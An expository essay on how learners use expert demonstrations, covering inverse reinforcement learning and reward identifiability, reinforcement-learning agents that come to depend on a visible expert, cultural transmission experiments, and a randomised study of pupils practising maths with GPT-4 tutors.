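A language model can have much world knowledge before it sees any demonstration, since its training text describes what happens when people heat food or put a cup in a cabinet. *EVOKE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a model uses this knowledge after learning from demonstrations. It mainly used a 3-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks.

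They first gave the untrained model a goal, the history so far and a possible action, and recorded its internal activity before the action took place. A *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on that activity, then predicted whether the object would end up held, inside a container, hot, clean or cool. The team tested the probe on actions whose outcomes differed at different points in the same game, so it could not get the answer from the action's wording alone. The probe was right 97.7% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the outcome. When they repeated the test for two of the outcomes with random weights in place of the trained ones, accuracy fell to between 65% and 68%.

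Guo and colleagues then trained the model to imitate 16,247 steps from successful demonstrations. It won only 60.4% of games in unfamiliar rooms. They also tested it in 812 situations, each with two alternative goals that required different actions. It chose the right action for both goals in 19.5% of the situations. More than half of its wrong choices would have been right for the other goal.

A policy can learn this kind of habit from demonstrations because each one shows a situation with only one goal. If the expert washes the cup in every demonstration that reaches a sink with a dirty cup, the policy can learn "at the sink, wash the cup" without connecting the action to a goal. Guo and colleagues' method, EVOKE, keeps the situation the same and changes the goal. A program carries out the possible actions, and a larger language model judges which of them advance each goal. The policy learns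 to rank those actions above the others, especially above the mistakes it is most likely to make, and is then tested without the larger model.

| Further training after the demonstrations | Unfamiliar games won | Correct for both goals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 19.5% |
| Ranking actions, original goals only | 85.9% | 24% |
| Imitating good actions, several goals | 84.3% | 44% |
| Ranking actions, several goals (EVOKE) | 91.8% | 47% |

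The probes worked about equally well before and after this training, which supports the view that EVOKE changed how the policy used its knowledge of these outcomes. But choosing by the goal explains only part of the improvement in the table. Ranking with the original goals raised the share of games won by 25 points, partly because the policy made far fewer invalid moves (4.2 per game instead of 11.9), but it barely affected the test with two goals. Even with EVOKE, the policy failed the two-goal test more than half the time.

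The probes also cover only the immediate result of an action. A policy might represent that washing a cup makes it clean and still be unable to work out a sequence of ten actions. EVOKE's labels come from actions carried out in the game, sometimes followed by a few more steps, so its training could have taught the policy something new about such sequences as well as drawing on what the policy already represented.

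## Inferring the expert's goal

A policy trained on demonstrations can learn to wash the cup at the sink without learning why anyone would want a clean cup. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer the goal by looking for a reward function that would make the expert's behaviour sensible, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. The learner can then plan or train with the inferred reward function alone. None of the novices in Keßler and colleagues' maze learned this way.

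Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave three algorithms for inferring a reward function from behaviour, one of which needs only a limited set of recorded attempts. They called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Economists similarly argued in the 1970s that people change their decision rules when a government changes its policy, so forecasts based on the old rules fail. They concluded that forecasters need to know what people are trying to achieve. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give this as a reason to look for the expert's actual reward rather than any reward that reproduces its behaviour.

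### Bait and fish

Suppose an expert angler fishes in a lake with trout and perch. The red bait catches a trout 90% of the time and a perch otherwise, and the blue bait does the reverse. The angler nearly always uses red. A learner could conclude that the angler wants trout or likes using red bait.

To put numbers on this, let the angler choose by the softmax rule with β = 1, and let a trout be worth 3 and a perch nothing. Red bait is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and blue bait 0.3, so the angler uses red 92% of the time. An angler who gets 2.4 for using red bait and nothing for any fish will use it just as often. So will an angler who gets 1.2 for using red and 1.5 for each trout. Now swap the effects of the baits and let all three anglers know about it:

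| What the angler gets a reward for | Uses red before the swap | Uses red after the swap | Catches a trout after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout | 92% | 8% | 83% |
| Red bait | 92% | 92% | 17% |
| Some of each | 92% | 50% | 50% |

A learner could watch these anglers for years before the swap and still not tell them apart. If it inferred the wrong reward, it will do no better after the swap than a learner that copied the choice of red bait.

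### How much the behaviour leaves open

A reward function that gives the same reward for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that most clearly separates the expert's policy from worse ones. This excludes the constant reward, but it doesn't reliably find the right one. If no reward on the lake can exceed 3, rewarding red bait separates the two baits by 3, while rewarding trout separates them by only 2.4. A learner that could reward actions would therefore choose the reward for red bait. Ng and Russell considered only rewards for states, which avoids this particular mistake.

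Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much remains open. They assume that the expert chooses by the softmax rule, and that the learner knows the expert's policy, the transitions and the discount factor perfectly. The learner can then pick any value function v it likes, and exactly one reward function will produce both that v and the expert's policy:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

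Here λ is 1/β, so a higher λ means a more random expert, and v includes a small bonus for acting randomly. On the lake, the whole reward is on the bait if a caught trout has a value of 0, and on the fish if it has a value of 3. The policy doesn't indicate which value is right.

Counting the unknowns on the six-square grid gives the same result. There are four squares to move from and four actions on each, so the reward function has 16 numbers. The policy supplies only three independent numbers per square, since the four probabilities must add up to 1. That leaves four numbers free, one for each square.

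Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the learner will use the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines which differences between rewards a learner can't detect from each source of data, such as demonstrations or comparisons between trajectories, and which of those differences affect a given use. The rewards in Cao and colleagues' formula differ only by potential-based shaping, so they all give the same best policy in the environment where the expert demonstrated the task, and a learner that stays in that environment can use any of them.

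*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) shows that the equivalence can fail once the transitions change. A shaped reward for an action includes a bonus for where the action leads. If the learner stores the total as a fixed number for that action, such as the 2.4 for using red bait, the bonus becomes wrong as soon as the action leads somewhere else.

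### Allowing rewards only for states

Fu and colleagues' method, *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), alternates between two kinds of training. A classifier learns to distinguish the expert's moves from the learner's, and the learner's policy trains to fool the classifier. The classifier scores each move with

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g depends only on the current state, and the learner keeps it as the inferred reward. The function h absorbs the shaping, and the learner discards it at the end.

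In the lake example, a reward that depends only on the state can't be given for choosing red bait, which is an action, so it has to be given for the trout. Fu and colleagues prove that this restriction is enough to recover the true reward, up to a constant, if the true reward also depends only on the state and the transitions link all the states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. Conversely, they prove that a reward that gives the right policy under every possible set of transitions must depend only on the state.

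Restricting the reward to states is an assumption about what experts want, and it depends on how the designer describes the situation. If "red bait on the hook" counts as a state, a state-only reward can again assign value to the bait. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because no chain of links connects the states with bait on the hook to the states with a fish in the net.

In one of Fu and colleagues' tests, an agent learned a reward in a small maze and then trained with it after a wall had moved from one side to the other. Only AIRL with a reward that depended only on the state reached the goal consistently. Versions whose reward could also depend on actions had learned to reward the expert's route, which the wall now blocked.

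In another test, the expert was a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs. An agent trained in the new body with the inferred reward learned to turn and crawl with its hind legs, and scored 130. A copied policy scored −59, and an agent trained on the true reward scored 316. Using the inferred reward worked much better than copying the expert's actions, but it achieved less than half the score of the true reward. The agent also had to learn to move again, because the reward contains no instructions for crawling.

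The restriction can lower performance when the learner stays in the expert's environment. On a standard running task there, AIRL scored 1,840 when it could reward actions and 892 when it couldn't.

### Watching the expert in a second environment

The learner can also watch the expert where the baits work differently, instead of restricting the reward. Let x be the angler's reward for using red bait and y the reward for a trout. With β = 1, the logarithm of the odds of using red is x + 0.8y before the baits' effects are swapped and x − 0.8y afterwards. The original lake gives only one equation for the two unknowns. If the angler goes from 92% red to 8% red after the swap, the two equations give x = 0 and y ≈ 3.

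Cao and colleagues prove that a learner can recover the reward up to a constant if it knows the expert's policy in two sufficiently different environments. Knowing the expert's policy under two different discount factors in the same environment can also be enough, because an expert that cares less about the future gives less weight to later rewards but the same weight to immediate ones.

In practice, the learner has to estimate the policy from a limited number of choices. Suppose red bait at the second lake catches trout 88% of the time instead of 90%, and blue bait 12% instead of 10%. An angler who likes red bait still uses it 92% of the time, while an angler who wants trout uses it 91%. In theory the learner can identify the goal from the two lakes, but it would need to see thousands of casts to tell these anglers apart.

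*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which the learner infers the opposite of the expert's goal. There are two states, and the expert wants to be in one of them. In one training environment its actions don't affect which state it ends up in, and in the other they barely do. The expert therefore acts almost at random, which fits the goal of avoiding that state nearly as well as the goal of reaching it. This pair of environments passes the exact test for identifying the reward, but a learner that infers the reversed reward will do badly in environments where actions do matter.

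They replace the yes-or-no test with an angle θ, which measures how differently two environments hide parts of the reward. If the expert's behaviour in both environments is within ε̂ of optimal for the inferred reward, then in any new environment the learner loses at most

ε = ε̂ / [ ησ sin²(θ/2) ]

where η and σ depend on the problem and on how randomly the expert acts. Reducing the angle from 90° to 10° makes this bound about 66 times larger. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward inferred from a single environment transfers to others that are similar enough to it.

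They note that the constants in these bounds tend to be large, and that transfer generally becomes harder as the expert acts less randomly. For example, if an angler uses red bait 92% of the time, we get some indication of how much better it is than other bait, but if the angler always uses it, we learn only that it is better. The proofs also require the agent to visit every state often enough. In tests on a windy grid, the expert demonstrated the task once with a north wind and once with an east wind. The inferred rewards transferred better to a south wind when the training winds were stronger, because stronger winds made the two training environments differ more.

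### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

A learner that can choose where to watch the expert should pick the environments that rule out the most wrong goals. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) presents a method for this. The learner first watches the expert in each available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment where the expert's behaviour would depend most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

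Villin and colleagues prove that after the initial phase, the learner's error falls roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, however many environments there are to choose from. In an environment outside this collection, further error can remain from parts of the reward that matter there but do not affect the expert's behaviour in any of the available environments. More demonstrations in those environments don't reduce this error.

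They tested the method on randomly generated problems with 20 states, using 100 demonstrations and then 1,000 new environments. The table gives the greatest loss compared with the best policy, multiplied by 100, for two collections of ten training environments. The environments in the even collection all differed from each other by similar amounts, while some in the uneven collection were much more alike than others.

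| What the learner did | Even collection | Uneven collection |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred a reward, choosing environments from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Inferred a reward, taking environments in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Learned one policy by imitation across environments | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| Inferred a reward from one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Cloned the expert in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

A reward inferred from one environment did worse than a cloned policy, so inferring a goal gave no advantage by itself. In the even collection, most of the improvement came from seeing the expert in several environments, which also helped a single imitated policy. Inferring the reward then reduced the remaining loss.

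In a separate test with 100 mazes, choosing mazes from the start worked as well with 20 demonstrations as taking turns did with 100. The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that it has no preference among the squares it can reach.

The method has so far worked only in small environments where the learner knows the transitions and how randomly the expert acts. It also needs the expert to be present. If the expert leaves when the learner has seen only the original lake, the learner can still find out what the baits do by fishing, but not whether the expert wanted trout.

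### What groups of anglers pass on

People can avoid this problem by telling each other what to aim for. Roberts-Gaal and colleagues used a fishing game to test which kind of advice survives as people pass it on. They divided 1,093 participants into 12 chains, each with six generations of about 15 people. Each bait caught one kind of fish 90% of the time and another kind 10%. In six chains the baits always worked the same way, and in the other six their effects reversed between generations, but the true worth of each kind of fish never changed.

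The first generation received a message recommending either the best bait or the best fish. Each person read a message, made 12 casts, and could then edit the message for the next generation. People who had chosen the right bait more often were more likely to have their message passed on. They did not know this, or that the baits might change. They saw a market price for each catch, but it did not help them tell which bait was better. Any difference between the chains therefore had to come mostly from which messages were passed on, not from people planning for a change.

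| Final generation | Messages that mentioned bait | Messages that mentioned fish |
|---|---|---|
| Stable chains | 95.5% | 23.6% |
| Variable chains | 79.8% | 78.7% |

Roberts-Gaal and colleagues predicted that advice about fish would be common in the variable chains, but they did not expect advice about bait to remain so common there. Of the messages about bait, 68% described what a bait did instead of recommending it. One participant wrote that Zigu bait "seems to consistently catch Addish fish". This was true for the writer, because the baits never changed within a generation, but out of date for the next reader.

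The outdated advice may be why only the stable chains clearly improved. Their odds of choosing the right bait rose by about 8.5% per generation. The estimated rise for the variable chains was 3.3%, which could be due to chance. But the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the experiment is only weak evidence that the stable chains improved faster than the variable ones.

The experiment doesn't test whether people can infer a goal from behaviour, because the messages stated the goal in words.

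### When a goal is worth the trouble

A learner that knows only the goal has to find the right bait. Suppose it starts with one of the two baits at random, keeps the same bait after catching a trout, and switches after catching a perch. Over 12 casts it can expect about 9.5 trout, whether or not the baits have swapped. A learner that copies the red bait can expect 10.8 trout if the baits haven't swapped and 1.2 if they have. Copying catches more trout on average if the chance of a swap is below about 13%.

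This calculation assumes that the learner already knows the goal, but inferring it takes work too. For every reward it considers, the learner has to solve an ordinary reinforcement learning problem to work out how an expert with that reward would behave, which it wouldn't need to do if it only copied the red bait. Villin and colleagues report that these calculations account for most of the computation in any method that infers the goal this way.

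People seem to consider some of these drawbacks when deciding whether to watch someone. In *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) had people play a game where they had to reach a treasure chest. Coloured barriers blocked some chests, and only one of several wizards had the amulet that opened a barrier. At each turn, players could either move and lose 3 points or watch another character take a step and lose 1 point. They lost 5 points if they talked to a wizard.

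Suppose two wizards stand six steps away from the player in opposite directions. Going to the wrong one first wastes 12 moves and a conversation, which loses 41 points. A guess is wrong half the time, so watching an expert saves up to about 20 points on average, the equivalent of 20 steps. But the expert may want a different chest and not need the amulet, and then its route gives no information about the wizards.

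Ying and colleagues' model makes this comparison at every step. For each goal and belief the other character might have, it estimates how long the player would have to watch and how much searching would remain afterwards. It then averages the totals, giving more weight to the goals and beliefs that better explain the character's moves so far. The player watches if this average is lower than the estimate for searching alone. In this game, inferring the other character's goal helps the player learn about the world, even if the player doesn't share that goal.

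The team recruited 321 people for four experiments and analysed data from 298. In every experiment, the model's predictions of how long people would watch correlated with their behaviour at 0.90 or above, although the team had not fitted the model to human data. Models that left out either the other character's goals or the cost of watching did much worse.

The last experiment included a novice that didn't know which wizard had the amulet. It went to the nearest wizard, and players could tell from its next move whether it had found the amulet. Players preferred to watch the novice when there were few wizards and it stood near one, but when there were many, a single visit ruled out very little, and players watched the expert.

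Levy and colleagues had found no evidence that people weigh costs and benefits when choosing among social learning strategies. The two results are compatible, because Ying and colleagues' players chose between watching and searching rather than between copying and inferring. They also knew the cost of each option, and the experiment attached no cost to the mental effort of inferring a goal. The players watched more than the model predicted, perhaps out of curiosity or caution.

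### Wanting what the expert wants

A learner can know that the expert wants trout without sharing that goal. In machine learning, the designer can easily make the learner adopt the goal by training it on the inferred reward. It is less clear whether people come to want something because they have seen someone else pursue it.

*On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) reviews the evidence and distinguishes *ends*, which a person values for their own sake, from *means*, which are useful only for getting something else. Much of the apparent evidence that people adopt ends from others could instead show that they adopt means. When people in Najar and colleagues' experiments copied a demonstrator's symbol, they may have believed that it was more likely to win money. In another experiment, reading about someone trying to earn money made people pursue money more, but only if they already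 cared about money.

Rigoli considers studies with plastic discs the best evidence. In one study, children aged three to five received a disc for each correct answer, but the discs did not improve their performance. After they saw other children receive discs, they did better on another task that earned them discs. They had never seen anyone exchange a disc for anything, so Rigoli concludes that they had come to value the discs in their own right. But the children could have guessed that the discs were useful because other children were collecting them.

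Experiments on rats suggest a way to test this. Parkinson and colleagues repeatedly showed rats a visual cue before giving them sugar water, and later made the sugar water unpleasant by pairing it with a drug that caused sickness. The rats still pressed a lever to see the cue. They had come to value the cue itself, which was originally only a sign of food. The equivalent test for the children would be to show them that the discs buy nothing and see whether they still work to get the discs.

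The rats' behaviour also makes goals harder to infer. An angler who has caught trout with red bait for 20 years may have come to like the red bait too, so the angler in the table who gets a reward for both could be the realistic one. In that case, a learner that inferred that the expert wanted only trout would be slightly wrong about the expert, though better off after the swap.

Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, propose that adopting other people's ends slows changes in a society's values. When circumstances change, people's own rewards and punishments lead them towards new values, but imitating others keeps them closer to the old ones. People probably adopt ends mostly from those who seem similar to them or have high status. They suggest that medieval French serfs were more likely to take their values from other serfs than from nobles, who had higher status but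 seemed too different. Rigoli and Lennon illustrate the theory with history but do not test it.

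## Depending on the expert's presence

An angler who has come to want trout, as the expert does, still has to know which bait catches them. If the expert fishes from the same bank every day, the angler can copy the bait on the expert's hook and never learn which bait to choose. The angler then won't know what to use when the expert stays home. A learner can become dependent in this way even if nobody rewards it for copying.

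### Why reward can favour following

Suppose that before each search of the six-square grid, a coin toss decides whether the 10 is at C and the 4 at F, or the other way round. Only the expert knows the result. A learner on its own does best by always going right twice, which earns 9 or 3, an average of 6. A learner that walks behind the expert earns 8 when the 10 is at C and 9 when it is at F, an average of 8.5.

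Reinforcement learning can find the second policy by trial and error. At first the learner moves at random. From D, going up or right tends to earn a reward in searches where the expert went the same way. After a good search, the learner becomes more likely to make the same moves when it sees the same things. Only the expert's position helps it predict which move will earn a reward, so it ends up following the expert, although all its rewards come from reaching C or F.

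Borsa, Munos and colleagues (2017), in *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, state the advantage in general terms. Let s be the learner's own situation and e what it can see of the expert. Then

best score with π(a | s, e) ≥ best score with π(a | s)

because a learner that sees the expert can always ignore it. The inequality says nothing about what happens when e disappears. If the expert is present throughout training, no update ever depends on how the learner acts alone.

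If the 10 is always at C, a follower and a learner that knows the route both earn 8 on every search, so reward doesn't favour either. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* makes this argument more generally. If a learner can see everything that affects its reward and keeps a separate value for every situation, the expert's behaviour makes no difference to the correct values. Reward favours following only if the learner lacks some information or can't make full use of what it sees.

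### A learner that waited for its teacher

Borsa and colleagues trained a learner to find a goal in a set of connected rooms. In the two-room version, the goal was in one of eight corners, chosen at random for each episode. A teacher that knew the right corner went straight there. The learner got a reward for reaching the goal and nothing for watching or copying the teacher.

The teacher made no difference to the learner's final performance when the learner could see the whole building and the goal. When the goal was invisible, learners with a teacher learned to reach it in fewer steps than learners alone, whose best option was to visit the corners in turn. The teacher also helped learners that could see only the squares around them, even if the goal was visible at close range, because the teacher's route narrowed down where the goal could be.

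With this limited view, learners did equally well whether or not they could see the goal, which suggests they relied entirely on the teacher. They looked for the teacher, got as close to it as they could and followed it to the goal. They could do the same in a building of nine rooms without further training.

Without the teacher, Borsa and colleagues' learner went to the goal only if the goal was already in view. Otherwise it stayed in the room where it had started, as if waiting for the teacher. It had crossed the building many times but had not learned its way around, because it could always follow the teacher. More guided walks would only have made it better at following, though they would probably have helped the model-free follower in Keßler and colleagues' maze to manage alone.

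To end the dependence, Borsa and colleagues hid the teacher with a probability that rose in stages from 0.25 to 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with the first increase after 250,000 steps. At the end, the learner could find the goal by itself. But it trained alone in the last stage, so it may have learned much of what it knew about the building then. Comparing it with a learner that trained alone from the beginning, for the same number of steps, would show how much the teacher contributed.

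### When exploring alone is expensive

Borsa and colleagues' teacher had information that the learner lacked. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021) studied experts whose only advantage was skill. Their game, Goal Cycle, has three identical-looking goal tiles on a grid, which agents must visit repeatedly in a certain order. The tiles move between episodes, and nothing on the grid shows the order. An agent gets a reward of 1 for the first goal it enters and for each later goal in the right order, and loses 1.5 for a wrong one.

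After the first goal, the agent has two tiles to choose from, so a guess earns ½ × 1 − ½ × 1.5 = −0.25 points on average. Guessing still benefits an agent that can use the result, because one guess reveals the order and every correct goal after that earns 1 point. An agent that has not yet learned to use the result just loses points on average by guessing. All the agents that trained alone learned to enter one goal and stop, for a total of 1 point.

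Ordinary reinforcement learners that shared the grid with experts did the same. Ndousse and colleagues explain why with a simpler example, in which an agent has to pick up a key and open a door to reach the only reward. A policy-gradient learner changes its parameters θ in the direction

∇J = Σ ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) · R_t

where R_t is the total discounted reward after step t. If the learner watches an expert open the door but gets no reward itself in that episode, every R_t is 0, so the whole sum is 0. The demonstration leaves the learner's parameters unchanged.

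Q-learning has a similar problem. As long as the learner gets no reward, its values all shrink towards 0. A network that outputs 0 for everything has no error to correct, even when the learner sees the open door for the first time. The argument fits Goal Cycle less exactly, because the learner there gets a reward of 1 for its first goal. But it gets that reward whatever the expert does, so it can't learn from that reward to use the demonstration.

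Ndousse and colleagues' solution was to give the network a second task, which is to predict the next image from the current one and the learner's own action. If ŝ_{t+1} is the prediction, the network minimises

(1/T) Σ | s_{t+1} − ŝ_{t+1} |

in addition to its usual loss. When the expert is in view, the network can't predict the next image well without learning how the expert moves. Its mistakes provide a training signal even in episodes without any reward. The predictions train layers that the policy also uses, but they don't require the policy to copy anyone.

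With this *prediction loss*, most of the five runs ended with higher scores than the experts. The learners waited while an expert worked out the order and took the penalties for wrong guesses, then followed the expert. Agents trained alone with the prediction loss still stopped after one goal, so the network needed something useful to predict.

Ndousse and colleagues repeatedly tested one of the successful runs during training, both with experts and alone. At first the agent did well in both conditions. After about 500,000 episodes, its score with the experts continued to rise, but its score alone fell because it had stopped exploring when no expert was there. This agent lost a skill it once had, whereas Borsa and colleagues' learner had never learned its way around. With an expert nearby, trying an unknown goal risks a penalty of 1.5, while waiting takes only a little time, so training discouraged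 the exploration the agent would need alone.

Ndousse and colleagues then took the agent from about 500,000 episodes and continued training it, with no experts in 75% of the episodes. This version kept its ability to work alone, and with experts it did about as well as the original. It also did better alone than agents that had always trained alone, although those had never got past the first goal. Both results follow a single run, so they don't show how reliably the mixture works. They also changed the training just as the agent was becoming dependent, so the result is better evidence that solo practice can prevent dependence than that it can cure long-standing dependence.

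The learners' tendency to follow experts helped them in new environments that had their own experts. Ndousse and colleagues moved the learners, without further training, to a game with four goals and to a maze with a single hidden goal. The learners did better there than the experts from their original training would have. Those experts repeatedly visited the four goals in the wrong order. When the team removed the penalty for wrong goals from the original training, agents learned to solve the game by themselves and did not come to rely on the experts.

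### Hiding the expert partway through

Ndousse and colleagues removed the experts for whole episodes. The Cultural General Intelligence Team at DeepMind, whose cultural transmission metric appeared earlier, instead hid the expert during episodes so that an agent had a reason to remember what it had just seen. The team later republished the work as *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023).

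This gives the agent a reason to remember. Suppose the coin toss on the six-square grid happens once every ten searches instead of before each one. The table gives the average total for ten searches. A learner that doesn't know where the 10 is goes to F because it is the better guess.

| Learner | Expert there for all ten | Expert there for the first two | No expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows, remembers nothing | 85 | 65 | 60 |
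| Follows and remembers | 85 | 85 | 60 |
| Ignores the expert, tries F once and remembers the result | 82.5 | 82.5 | 82.5 |

Memory makes no difference to a follower's reward if the expert is always present, but it adds 20 points if the expert is hidden after two searches. The last learner needs no expert and loses only 2.5 points by finding out for itself.

Bhoopchand and colleagues' agents played a three-dimensional version of Goal Cycle, with hills, obstacles and at least four coloured spheres. Agents can follow the correct order in either direction, so a random guess at the order is right one time in three with four spheres and one time in twelve with five. An agent loses 1 point for each wrong sphere. In *probabilistic expert dropout*, the expert switches between visible and hidden with a small probability p at each time step. If p were 0.01, each visible or hidden period would last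 about 100 steps.

In a small, empty world with four spheres, training went through four phases. The agent first learned to move, with little improvement in its score. It then learned to follow the expert. In the third phase, it remembered the order of the spheres and continued while the expert was hidden. In the fourth, it tried spheres until it found the order by itself, like the learner in the last row of the table. It then went round faster than the expert, a scripted bot that always passed through the exact centre of each sphere.

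Ndousse and colleagues' agent changed in the opposite direction, from working alone to depending on experts. This may be because its experts were always present, while Bhoopchand and colleagues' agent had to work alone for part of the time. Following an expert seems to have been a necessary step towards independence in this game, since an agent that trained without one avoided the spheres.

Bhoopchand and colleagues wanted their final agent to be able to learn from whoever it met, so they did not want it to become fully independent. They used *automatic domain randomisation*, which widens the range of training worlds when the agent is using the expert well and narrows it when the agent is not. In an experiment where only the size of the world grew, this was enough to keep the agent out of the fourth phase.

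They also trained agents with one component missing, using ten runs for each version. Agents scored nothing if they lacked an expert, memory or an *attention loss*, a training task similar to the prediction loss in which the network predicts where the expert is relative to the agent. Without this loss, agents treated the expert as irrelevant.

Agents learned to score points faster without dropout, but they did worse once the expert left. Bhoopchand and colleagues let an expert demonstrate for 900 steps and then removed it for nine more periods of the same length. The agent trained without dropout failed as soon as the expert was gone, while the one trained with it continued to do well for several of them, even though no training episode had lasted longer than two periods.

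The preprint reports a cultural transmission score of 0.85 for the best agent on held-out tasks with four spheres, in empty worlds larger than any in its training. Scores were lower with five spheres. The expert was a recording of a human player, and all the human demonstrations came from one member of the team. An agent could score 0.85 by following the expert perfectly and then getting 40% of the expert's score after the expert leaves, or by getting 85% of the expert's score throughout. The test in which the agent spent nine periods alone is clearer evidence that it remembered.

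The agent also remembered bad demonstrations. When the expert visited the spheres in a wrong order and then left, the agent kept following that order, although this lost it points. Its experts in training had almost always been right, so it had no experience of deciding when to stop trusting one. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with a mixture of good and bad experts.

They also point out that the agent could be remembering either the order of the spheres or just a path through the world. Both lead to the same spheres as long as the spheres don't move. Rearranging them at the moment the expert leaves would show which one the agent remembers.

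### Memory and weights

The weights of Bhoopchand and colleagues' agent stayed fixed during the tests, so the human player's demonstration changed only the state of its *LSTM*, a part of the network that carries information from one time step to the next. This differs from how Keßler and colleagues' novices learned from their expert. Bhoopchand and colleagues found a single unit in the LSTM whose activity showed whether the expert was present.

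The agent loses this information at the end of the episode. The next episode has new spheres and a new order, so the agent needs another demonstration. Its weights hold more general skills, such as how to find an expert, follow it and remember where it went. It learned these skills over a long training period with scripted bots. The human player changed only its short-term memory.

Before Borsa and colleagues hid the teacher, their learner's weights held a way of following a teacher that worked in any building. Afterwards, the weights held what the learner needed to find its way around one building without a teacher. Neither version could watch a route once and then repeat it alone in the same episode.

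### An expert with little to offer

In Multi-Agent Craftax, the open-world environment in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, agents collect resources, make tools and fight off monsters, and they get a reward for each of 22 achievements. The paper compares agents that could see the experts throughout, for the first 50 steps or not at all. The experts gave agents no measurable benefit, and adding the prediction loss did not change this.

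| Agents | Achievements, ordinary training | Achievements, with prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| Could see the experts throughout | 14.44 | 15.44 |
| Could see them for 50 steps | 14.68 | 15.12 |
| Could not see them | 15.44 | – |

The experts averaged 15.84, so the cultural transmission scores, with the two halves of the formula combined, are:

Without the prediction loss: (−1.00 − 0.76) / 31.68 ≈ −0.056

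With it: (0 − 0.32) / 31.68 ≈ −0.010

The caption of the paper's results table swaps these two scores, but the main text has them right. Each has an uncertainty of about 0.08, so neither differs clearly from zero.

Agents that couldn't see the experts did so well that an agent matching the experts exactly, both while they were present and after they disappeared, would have scored only about 0.025. The invisible experts were still in the world, and agents could use the crafting tables the experts left behind. In a separate experiment, four agents learned together without experts, and more than 90% of the time they used a table that another agent had built. Agents can therefore benefit from each other's work without learning anything from watching it.

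The Craftax scores also measure something different from Bhoopchand and colleagues' 0.85. Each of the three Craftax conditions used a separately trained agent, whereas Bhoopchand and colleagues tested the same agent in all three. The scores therefore show whether seeing an expert during training produces a better agent, but not whether an agent trained with an expert would do much worse without one.

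The paper suggests that the agents were too far apart to learn from each other, since their field of view is limited. When the researchers rewarded agents for staying close together, the agents did so but collected fewer achievements. Staying close means exploring less and sharing the same resources. In Goal Cycle, by contrast, following an expert avoids a penalty of 1.5 for each wrong guess. Agents seem to follow experts, and so risk depending on them, only when following earns more reward than exploring.

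### Pupils with an AI tutor

A pupil with a chatbot can do better on a set of maths exercises by asking for the answers than by working them out. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when the chatbot is then taken away, in a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand pupils in about 50 classes at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised it, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem was similar to one of the practice problems, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the pupils' grades.

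The classes differed only in what they could use while practising. The control group had their books and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a chat program built on GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was given the teachers' solutions, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints rather than answers. The scores below run from 0 to 1. Each AI group's score is the control group's average plus the estimated effect of that group's program.

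| Group | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| GPT Base | 0.421 (48% higher) | 0.267 (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor | 0.645 (127% higher) | 0.317 (1% lower) |

GPT Base helped pupils during practice but lowered their exam scores by an estimated 0.054, with a standard error of 0.022, so the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.10. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but made no clear difference to exam scores. The pupils with GPT Base seem to have learned less from the exercises than classmates who had worked through them. Unlike Ndousse and colleagues' agent, they had probably not lost a skill they once had, because the exam came straight after practice.

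GPT Base was also often wrong. When the researchers asked it to solve each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Its mistakes could have misled pupils, so *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the preprint of the study, checks whether pupils did worse in the exam on problems whose practice versions GPT Base tended to get wrong. Errors in reasoning, by far the more common kind, sharply lowered practice scores but had little effect on the exam. Even on problems that GPT Base always got right, the estimated loss in exam score was 0.035, though with a standard error of 0.027 this is fairly weak evidence. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the main problem was pupils using the program as a "crutch". The most common message pupils sent it was a request for the answer.

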